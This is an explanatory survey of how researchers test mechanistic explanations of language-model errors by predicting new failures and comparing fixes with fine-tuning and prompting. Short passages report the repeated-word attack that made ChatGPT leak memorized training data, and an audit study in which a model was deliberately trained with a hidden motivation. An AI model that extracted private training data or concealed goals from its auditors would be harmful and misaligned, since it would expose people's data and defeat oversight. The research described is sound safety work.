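The E4B edit worked on new wording and beat its controls, but the localization procedure that led to it was unstable. When the researchers repeated the localization on six other loops from the same model, the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had edited. Neuron rankings within the edited layer also varied greatly. For different loops on the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent on average. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore treat the localization as a way to suggest edits to try, and do not claim to have found the circuit that causes the loops.

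## Does the explanation predict other errors that the same fix repairs?

New instances and rephrasings are variations on an error that somebody has already seen. A harder test is to use the explanation to find unreported errors and apply the same fix to them. For the invented model, this would mean checking whether it wrongly names Istanbul as Turkey's second-largest city, and whether halving the famous-city head's output corrects the answer.

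An explanation fails this test if the errors it predicts occur but the fix doesn't repair them, since they may have a different cause. The researcher also needs a comparison group of similar prompts that the explanation marks as safe. If the model fails on 20 of 50 prompts marked as risky, that is strong evidence for the explanation when the model fails on only 2 of 50 safe prompts, but almost no evidence when it fails on 18 of them.

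Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call this kind of prediction the strongest form of evaluation. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and no other men appear. A neuron that produces masculine wording might respond to doctors or to men, and both explanations fit every training example. Only text that breaks the pattern, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can show which explanation is right. Lee, Liu and colleagues also assess four common families of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and conclude that none yet produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

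### How a repeated word comes to look like a first word

When a user asks them to repeat a word many times, several language models eventually drift into unrelated text. Researchers found in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes output memorized training data when this happened, so the bug is also a security problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* offers an explanation that led to a prediction about other inputs.

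The explanation starts from something that models do on ordinary text. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to look up must still put its weight somewhere. It usually puts most of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sinks seem to help models write fluently. LLaMA-2 creates one in three steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. LLaMA-2 has no direct signal for absolute position, but the heads in this layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.
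2. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to this mark and add a very large vector to the residual stream at that position.
3. Heads in later layers give that position a large share of their attention.

The first layer therefore detects tokens that have no different tokens to attend to, rather than the first position as such. In a long run of one word, nearly everything a token can attend to is a copy of itself, so the layer marks the repeated tokens too. The same neurons then add large vectors to these tokens, and later heads attend to them as if each one began the text.

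The researchers shortlisted neurons by how much they add at the special token that begins a text, a step that required no repeated words. They then kept the neurons whose removal shrank the large values on repeated words. This left one neuron in LLaMA-1 and two each in LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the large values both at the start of the text and on repeated words, which is good evidence that both have a common source. The result doesn't by itself show that the large values cause the drift.

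### Why the model can't tell a long run from a single word

The paper also proves a theorem about prompts of k tokens followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the model's internal state at the last copy approaches the state it would have if that token stood alone.

The proof for one layer is short. The attention output at the last copy is a weighted average of one vector per token. Let a be the total weight on the prompt. All the copies have the same vector, v, so:

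output = a × (weighted average over the prompt) + (1 − a) × v

If the token stood alone, the output would be v. The difference between the two is a × (weighted average over the prompt − v), and its length is at most 2ra, where r is the length of the longest vector. Each token's weight is at most c/n for some constant c, so a is at most kc/n and:

difference ≤ 2rkc ÷ n

Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. The researchers then extend the result from one layer to many.

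The theorem applies to models like LLaMA, which use position only to calculate attention weights. GPT-2 instead adds position information to each token's vector, so copies of the same token have different vectors and the proof doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't determine how many copies are enough, because c could be large. In the experiments, sinks appeared after several hundred repetitions in LLaMA-1 and several thousand in LLaMA-3.

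In the experiment, some words didn't produce sinks in LLaMA-2 however they were repeated, and the paper suggests other factors are involved. These words may need more repetitions, or they may not become sinks even at the start of a text. Running each word alone through the model would help distinguish these possibilities, since the theorem is only that a long run of a word ends up resembling the single word.

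### A prediction about text without repetition

The researchers next looked at which heads do the marking in LLaMA-2. For many tokens, a single head is enough, and different heads handle different groups of tokens. This implies that a sequence of tokens from the same group should also trigger the fault, even if no token repeats. The original bug alone would not suggest this, and a filter that blocks repeated words would not catch it.

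The paper gives two short examples in which the predicted tokens acquired abnormally large internal values. This confirms the prediction about the model's internal state, but the researchers did not count how often such sequences make the output go wrong. They explain that leaked training data is hard to recognize. They could instead have counted drift into unrelated text, which is easier to recognize, along with failures on similar sequences that mix tokens from different groups.

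The prediction also depends on the first layer's behaviour, which is the part of the mechanism with the narrowest support. The researchers found the neurons that create sinks in four models, but the first layer's behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2.

### What the patch repaired and what it damaged

If the explanation is right, a fix should preserve the useful sink at the first token and prevent any others. The patch leaves the neuron unchanged at the first token, because switching it off there would remove that sink. At every later position, the patch replaces the neuron's value with the one from the second token. This relies on the value at the second token being normal.

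The evidence that this works consists of examples in which patched models handle repeated words better. Without a count of successes and failures, nobody can calculate a net repair rate or compare the patch with a similar change to other neurons. The researchers did measure damage, using five standard benchmarks. These are the scores before and after the patch, in percent:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
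|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
| AI2-ARC | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

The paper calls these changes negligible, which seems fair for LLaMA-2. The largest drop, on TruthfulQA in LLaMA-1, was a net loss of 15 questions out of 817. All five of Mistral's scores fell, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the patch may slightly damage that model. Text that is supposed to be repetitive, such as a table or the chorus of a song, would be more likely to reveal damage than ordinary exam questions.

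The paper reports that the patch also works on the predicted sequences without repetition, but gives no success rate for them. There is some reason to doubt this result, because the patch treats the second token's value as normal, and in both published examples of such sequences that value is already abnormally large. Copying it to later positions would probably preserve the fault. Using a fixed value recorded from ordinary text should avoid this.

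So the explanation passed the first half of the test, at least internally, and the second half remains open. The researchers also acknowledge that the patch does not remove the underlying weakness. The first layer still can't distinguish a long run from a single word, and the patch blocks only one consequence of this.

Later work supports the general account of sinks. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace them to attention's averaging, which leaves the first token with a different variance from later ones, and to a few neurons that greatly amplify the difference. They could create a sink at any position by changing which tokens that position could attend to or by increasing the variance of its representation. This fits the repeated-word bug well, because averaging identical copies changes nothing, just as it changes nothing for a token that attends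 only to itself. But their experiments don't test whether the patch repairs the predicted errors.

### From activations to a fault in the training data

An explanation can also predict more than new failing prompts. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages, the explanation for this bug predicted what researchers would find in the training data.

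The clue came from a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction, while training the reconstructor to make better use of them. They scored the result as:

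variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions for being useful, whether or not they are true, and the verbalizer often invents details. When the researchers compared descriptions with the text the model had read, claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. The references to Russian were general and recurred through much of the transcript, so they were among the more reliable claims.

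Independent evidence also came from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. It reported that a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at an early word in the user's message, before any direct sign that the user spoke Russian. According to a description of a nearby word, the message was broken English, probably translated from Russian. The system card did not identify a cause in the training data.

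These signs fit the faulty training pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected and then found. Someone had translated the prompts in these pairs but not the responses, so traces of translation in a prompt would be the best available clue to the response's language.

The search could easily have found nothing, so its success supports the explanation. How strongly it does so depends on details the researchers don't give, such as how many faulty pairs there were and whether similar pairs exist in the training data of models that don't switch languages. These details matter because a large dataset may contain a few examples of almost any fault. Anthropic states in its summary of the research that these data caused the switching, while the paper says only that they corroborate the hypothesis.

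Neither account reports the direct test of retraining the model without the faulty pairs. The explanation also makes predictions that would be easier to test. The model should switch languages more often on English prompts translated from Russian or Korean than on similar prompts by native English speakers, and it should switch mostly to the languages in the faulty pairs. Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" only ruled out one word as the cause of one reply, and didn't identify a new group of prompts that should fail.

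Success in this case doesn't mean that the method usually finds the cause. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden motivation and gave it to an automated investigator. Without access to the training data, the investigator identified the motivation in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had an autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent when it had other tools alone.

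### Predicted failures that nobody tried to repair

A clearer prediction comes from a small model that completes Python code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to trace. One task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another.

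They found that one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. A second head then produces the double bracket if the average is high enough. An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show what should go wrong:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets produced |
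|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One: right |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two: right |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One: wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two: wrong |

Gao and colleagues produced both kinds of error in the real model. The long-list error occurred in the complete model as well as the isolated circuit, and became more likely as the internal value for nesting depth shrank. It also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability, although the researchers had traced the circuit only in a sparse model. These results are better evidence that the explanation predicts other errors than success on reworded prompts would be, because the two errors look unrelated but both follow from the averaging.

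They did not test a repair, but their explanation suggests one. An engineer could multiply the average by the number of tokens to turn it back into a count, then reset the threshold to 1.5. This should repair long nested lists but not the flat list after a comment, because the count there is still two. If the change repaired both errors, or neither, that would suggest the explanation was incomplete.

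In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters are on the line so far and compares that number with the line width. The researchers also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt this count. As with the brackets, understanding the mechanism helped to expose a weakness rather than repair one.

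### An account of right answers may leave out the errors

Many mechanistic explanations describe how a model gets a task right, and these may predict its errors poorly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". On such sentences, GPT-2 small usually assigns a higher probability to "Mary" but sometimes to "John". They took several published or automatically discovered circuits for this task, replaced the output of everything outside each circuit with an average, and checked whether the circuit still favored the same name as the full model.

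The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The best-known circuit, which has 26 heads, reproduced 15.2 percent of the model's errors. Only two names were possible answers, so the circuit gave the right one in the other 84.8 percent of cases. Silencing the rest of the model would therefore look like an excellent repair on this task, even though the explanation leaves out whatever caused most of the errors.

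Part of the difference could arise because models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and almost any change can then reverse the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally close scores, the difference shrank or disappeared on some multiple-choice science questions but remained on the sentences about names.

They then searched for heads to add to the 26-head circuit so that it would reproduce the errors. The final version added 63 combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 169 errors (75.1 percent), up from 32 (14.2 percent). Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, and random additions of the same size did worse. For some errors, the researchers could also trace how the added heads changed which name the circuit copied.

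Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their additions suggest a possible fix, switching off those heads at those positions in the full model. If the traced pathways cause the errors, this should correct many of the 169. Before the fix, the model should also make errors more often on sentences that activate the same pathways more strongly.

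## Do these fixes beat fine-tuning and prompting?

Engineers can already repair a model's errors by fine-tuning it on corrected examples or rewriting the prompt, and neither requires knowing anything about attention heads or neurons. Few experiments show a fix derived from a mechanistic explanation beating both. Such fixes beat fine-tuning most clearly when the training examples cover only one format or fit a wrong rule as well as the right one.

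### Usefulness and truth

Beating these baselines shows that an explanation is useful but not that it is true, and a true explanation can lose to them. Suppose halving the famous-city head repairs 70 percent of held-out errors, while adding "Answer with the seat of government" to the prompt repairs 95 percent. An engineer should use the prompt, but the head may still cause the error. For instance, the instruction could work by strengthening the capital head until it outweighs the famous-city head.

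A fix based on a false explanation can also beat fine-tuning the whole model. An engineer who wrongly blames layer 10 for a bug might fine-tune only that layer and get better results, because changing fewer weights often does less damage. Fine-tuning any of several other layers might have worked just as well.

Comparing a fix with fine-tuning or prompting can test whether an explanation is true if the explanation predicts where each method will succeed. If the explanation is right, halving the famous-city head should also correct errors about second-largest cities, while a model fine-tuned only on capitals may keep making them. The explanation would gain support if fine-tuning did better on capitals but the fix did better on second-largest cities.

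### What a fair comparison needs

Every method, including prompting, should get the same failures to learn from, the same correct answers to preserve, and similar tuning effort on cases excluded from the final scores. Comparing the best of 20 steering strengths with the first prompt tried is a poor test of prompting. A badly tuned fine-tuning baseline can also make a fix look good. For example, the LoRA baseline in *RESCUE* made Llama worse at the mathematics it was training on.

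The final scores should cover the original error, rephrasings of the prompt that caused it, and damage to the model's other behavior. A stronger edit usually fixes more errors but also does more damage, so it helps to compare methods at the same level of damage.

Even a careful comparison can give some methods more training data than others. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared steering on 11 tasks with LoRA and with ReFT, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small change to the activations instead of the weights. All the methods made changes of the same minimal complexity at every token. But the steering methods learned their direction from one labelled dataset and their strength from another, while the fine-tuning methods used only the second. Each task also had only 50 test prompts. A method that got 35 of them right would have a 95 percent confidence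 interval of 56 to 81 percent, so a small difference on one task is weak evidence that one method is better.

### The same training in different layers

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest comparison with fine-tuning. It keeps the training objective the same and varies which weights the training can update.

Earlier research suggested that models recall facts in two stages. Early MLP layers look up facts about a name and add them to the residual stream, then later attention heads and MLPs extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. If this is right, training only the extraction stage should change the answer to the trained prompt but leave the old fact in the model, where another kind of question might bring it out. Training the lookup stage should change the answer however the question is asked.

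Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of facts covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The other came from CounterFact, limited to facts that the model already gave a probability above 50 percent. In the main sports task, they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two. In another, they changed every athlete in one sport to a golfer.

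To find the lookup layers for sports, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other models, so the researchers chose the MLPs in those layers. They left out some attention heads that also affected the information about sports. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then the MLPs that most influence the answer through those components.

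The training minimized a weighted sum:

loss = λ₁ × (loss on the new answers) + λ₂ × (loss on facts to keep) + λ₃ × (loss on ordinary text)

They applied it to the lookup layers, to components found by tracing effects on the output, to random components, to all MLPs and to the whole model. The lookup, traced and random sets had the same number of weights.

On the prompt used in training, models trained at the different locations did about equally well at changing facts. When the researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, models trained at the lookup layers beat the others by more than 40 percent at giving the new sport. They also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. Their advantage was slight when a whole sport was changed to golf.

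In a related task, the models were trained to forget which athletes play basketball, without being given a new answer. All figures are percentages. A good result is low in the two basketball columns and high in the other two. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball, trained prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes' sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
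| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching (a fast estimate of activation patching) | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

The two tracing methods did badly here. With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the trained prompt but still chose it in 76.7 percent of multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model gave results much closer to those from training the lookup layers. Random guessing among the four sports offered would score about 25 percent, so the models trained in these two ways both seem to have been avoiding the answer. It is hard to tell from their scores which had less knowledge left.

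The random components are a weak control in this task, because training them barely changed even the answers to the trained prompt. A poorly chosen learning rate may be the reason. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended heavily on which part of the model they trained, but they searched for it only for the lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model. They trained the random components at the rate chosen for causal tracing. They did not use the multiple-choice scores to choose learning rates, so they did not tune the lookup edit to the test on which it later did best.

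They also tried to restore the old facts by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes whose sports had been changed, then testing them on the other half. If an edit had removed the facts, learning one athlete's sport shouldn't bring back another's. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the lost accuracy, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20 percent. But according to the paper's appendix, edits to the whole model, all MLPs or random components were competitive with the lookup edits, so the test is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7 percent, so the test couldn't distinguish between the edit locations.

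Probes could still decode the original sport from the early layers of models edited with the tracing methods, with almost perfect accuracy at the peak. This is less informative than it sounds, because the tracing methods mostly selected later layers, and editing a later layer can't change what earlier layers compute.

The results for individual athletes are still good evidence for the two-stage explanation, which predicted both the tie on the trained prompt and the gap on multiple-choice questions. A rival explanation is that early MLPs are a good place to train regardless of their function. Hase and colleagues had found that always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer. Training a block of MLPs just after the lookup layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

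The experiment also leaves open whether adding some multiple-choice examples to the whole-model training would have closed the gap, and it did not include a comparison with prompting. The researchers also replaced facts that the models had right. A naturally occurring bug could arise in either stage, so the lookup layers might not be the best place to repair it.

### When the examples fit the wrong rule

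We can't expect fine-tuning to correct a model if every training example fits both the wrong rule and the right one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's output matched the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time and their gender 87.4 percent of the time.

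Their method, SHIFT, repairs the classifier without any examples that separate gender from profession:

1. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether it has anything to do with the profession.
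3. The researchers switch off the features judged irrelevant.
4. They can then retrain the classifier on the original biased data, with those features still off.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test data. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 percent in the gender column. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of gender and profession.

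| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

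SHIFT beat Concept Bottleneck Probing, which classifies a text by how closely its representation matches a list of concepts. With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, so the explanation largely made up for the missing balanced examples. An engineer who already has balanced examples can train on them and skip the inspection.

The comparison between the two sets of 55 features is more relevant to whether the explanation is right. A person chose one set by reading what the features respond to and judging which were irrelevant. The other set contains the features that most affected the classifier's ability to identify gender, measured with labels that SHIFT never used. Both sets gave the same accuracy on professions, but the person's choices did 13 points better in the worst group. The feature descriptions evidently contained information that the measured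 effects did not.

Marks and colleagues planted this bug, though, by building the misleading cue into the data. SHIFT doesn't require knowing the cue beforehand, but they did know it, which would have made features about gender easier to recognize. They also switched off 55 of the 67 features they had found, and they don't report what happens when a random 55 are switched off instead. A natural bug may depend on cues that look relevant, or on features that nobody can interpret.

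### Prompting against steering

The best-known comparison with prompting is Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They asked Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to follow ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The main dataset had 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. A language model graded every response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

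score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any grade makes the overall score zero. The researchers also tested how well many of the methods could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
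| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts, smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat the steering methods even though their strength was tuned for each concept and the prompt had no such setting. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept and chose the one that did best on half the instructions.

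The linear probe detected concepts very well, but adding its direction to the activations did little to produce them. A steering fix may therefore fail because the direction is a poor way to control the model, even if the explanation is right about what the direction represents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the sparse autoencoder features did badly partly because they were poorly labelled. They labelled features using the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the features that best matched a tag. With labels from several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA isn't matched, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the features were scored on new concepts for which a good feature existed. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts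 than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier.

Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a feature does what its label describes, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who wants the best fix.

Another approach is to make steering imitate prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written under an instruction and ran them through the model with and without it. The difference in activations shows what the instruction does inside the model. It changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method whose strength depends on the current activation:

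change at a token = overall strength × max(0, activation · w + b) × steering vector

The method learns w, b and the steering vector during training. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and at giving the model a persona, but prompting was still better for complex instructions. The method trains on successful responses obtained by prompting, so it is little use for an error that no prompt corrects.

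Adding a topic to a response is also quite unlike repairing a bug. TruthfulQA is closer, because it tests for false answers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared steering and prompting on both tasks. TruthfulQA scores are out of 100 and AxBench scores are out of 2.

| Task and model | No change | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
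| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 58.7 | 80.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| AxBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

Steering did much better than prompting on truthfulness but worse at adding concepts. However, the researchers tuned the steering settings separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction. On TruthfulQA, Gemma did worse with this prompt than with no prompt, so a better prompt might close much of the gap.

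The new steering method starts from the difference between one concept's average activations and the average for all concepts. It then removes directions along which the other concepts vary more than the target does. Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90 percent of the training examples from a single topic. Without this filtering, the vector pointed mostly towards the topic and its score fell by 46 percent, compared with 12 percent with filtering. The failures researchers collect for a bug often share a topic or format too, so steering with a simple average may partly act on that topic or format.

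### A diagnosis that predicts which remedies will fail

Prompting should do badly when the cause of an error is something that an instruction can't change. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, proposes such a diagnosis for AI agents that repeat a tool call that has just failed. The software running an agent normally adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured the effect of this record on six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters:

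gain = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the record is added)

A positive gain would mean that the record discourages repetition. In a simulated office with 12 tools, the gain was negative for all six models, averaging about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by 2.8. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

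Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, to separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of learning that it failed. The text accounted for 83 percent of the increase. This suggests that the models are copying the call. If so, telling them not to repeat it should have little effect, and removing its exact text should have a large one. The instruction changed the log-probability of the failed call by +0.07 (interval −0.07 to +0.21). Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered it by 13.22.

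Gumaan based this diagnosis on changing the transcript and recording the probabilities of the model's outputs, not on internal measurements. The paper cites earlier work on attention heads that copy text, but Gumaan didn't test whether those heads were responsible for the repetition. The experiments show which part of the input makes repetition more likely, but not which components respond to it. A natural next test would be to switch off the suspected copying heads while keeping the transcript unchanged.

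In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks on its own. The right-hand column shows the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure.

| Change | Tasks solved | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 33% | 16% |
| Exact repeats blocked during generation | 42% | 8% |
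| Failed call deleted from the transcript | 33% | 80% |

Blocking exact repeats necessarily reduced them, and the agent didn't evade the block by reordering the arguments of the same call. The evidence that the instruction doesn't reduce repeats is weaker. On matched tasks, the interval for its effect runs from 44 percentage points fewer repeats to 12 points more, so its benefit could be larger than the 23 points from blocking. Although blocking was the best remedy for repetition, only the instruction increased the number of tasks solved, from 10 to 14. Preventing repeats also can't correct the agent's writing ordinary prose where it should have made a call, which accounted for about 18 percent of its actions.

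Deleting the failed call made repetition much worse, which Gumaan had not expected. Deletion should have helped if copying were the only cause. The model always chose its most likely next token, so when deletion restored the earlier transcript, it produced the same wrong call again. Gumaan concludes that the transcript must change after a failure but should not include the failed call. This is plausible, but it is partly based on the deletion result, so a fair test would need new remedies. The conclusion may also matter less for larger models, because the tendency to copy weakened with size within each model family.

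### Repair guided by failing text

Failures can also guide fine-tuning without any account of the model's components. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, studied models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They searched the models' solutions for short phrases that often appeared in wrong ones. For a phrase g, they calculated:

a(g) = correct solutions containing g ÷ all solutions containing g

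For a small model on school mathematics, the phrases with the lowest values included "there's a mistake" and "Let's recheck". For stronger models on harder problems, the lowest-valued phrases named particular operations, such as "the inverse of A". Wang and Chen treat these phrases as signs that a solution is going wrong, not as causes of the error.

They then searched pretraining text for the same phrases, trained the base model on 35 million tokens of the matching text, and repeated the reinforcement learning. A control model was trained the same way on text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". This control is well matched because it separates the effect of the choice of text from the effect of extra training. The figures are accuracies in percent. The mixture adds questions about general knowledge and common sense to the mathematics, and mid-training is a further stage of training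 after the main pretraining.

| Model and task | No extra text | Neutral text | Text chosen from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, text added before mid-training | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, text added after mid-training | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixture, text added after mid-training | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

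The neutral-text control matters most in the second row, where neutral text produced more than half of the 1.3-point gain, so the choice of text accounts for less than half. In the last row, the model did better with the chosen text than with neutral text, but worse than with no extra training.

The chosen text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. If the choice made no difference and the settings were independent, a result at least this good would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. But the settings share models and training text, so they aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that. Most comparisons used one training run, and accuracy varied by about one point between repeated runs. The first row averages three runs, and its two-point advantage over the control is about twice that variation.

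It is less clear that the chosen text repaired the diagnosed failures. After the extra training, OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 solutions instead of 591, but only 6.3 percent of those solutions were correct, up from 5.6 percent. For Qwen3-4B, solutions containing "the inverse of A" went from 0 to 49.9 percent correct, while their number rose from 56 to 2,219. The model may have gained a skill it had lacked, but the later figure probably covers many problems on which it had not used the phrase before. The neutral text improved success after the failure phrases by a similar amount, and Wang and Chen accept that they can't credit the overall gain to fixing those failures alone.

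A phrase search needs only the model's solutions and a way to mark them right or wrong. It would be a useful baseline for any mechanistic explanation that engineers use to choose training data. Text chosen using the explanation would have to fix more of the same errors than text chosen using the phrases, with the same number of tokens and no more damage elsewhere.

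## Why does the 9.8 versus 9.11 error have several explanations?

Researchers have attributed language models' claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 to neurons related to Bible verses, attention heads in one layer, the way models store digits, and a bias towards answering "yes". They disagree partly because they studied different models, prompts and stages of the computation. Also, nobody has tested the explanations against each other on a varied set of number pairs.

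The newest models have mostly stopped making this error. Opper's *Which number is larger?* polled 50 models on the similar pair 9.11 and 9.9, and 41 of 48 votes were right, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of the seven wrong votes came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that two of the explanations focus on.

### Neurons for dates and Bible verses

In October 2024 the research organization Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are active on a prompt. Monitor groups the neurons by concept and flags concepts that seem out of place. On the question about 9.8 and 9.11, it flagged neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. A plausible explanation is that the model treats the numbers as verses or dates and so puts 9.11 higher, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. *9.9 vs 9.11*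 (Liang, 2025) lists other contexts with the same ordering, such as software versions and book chapters.

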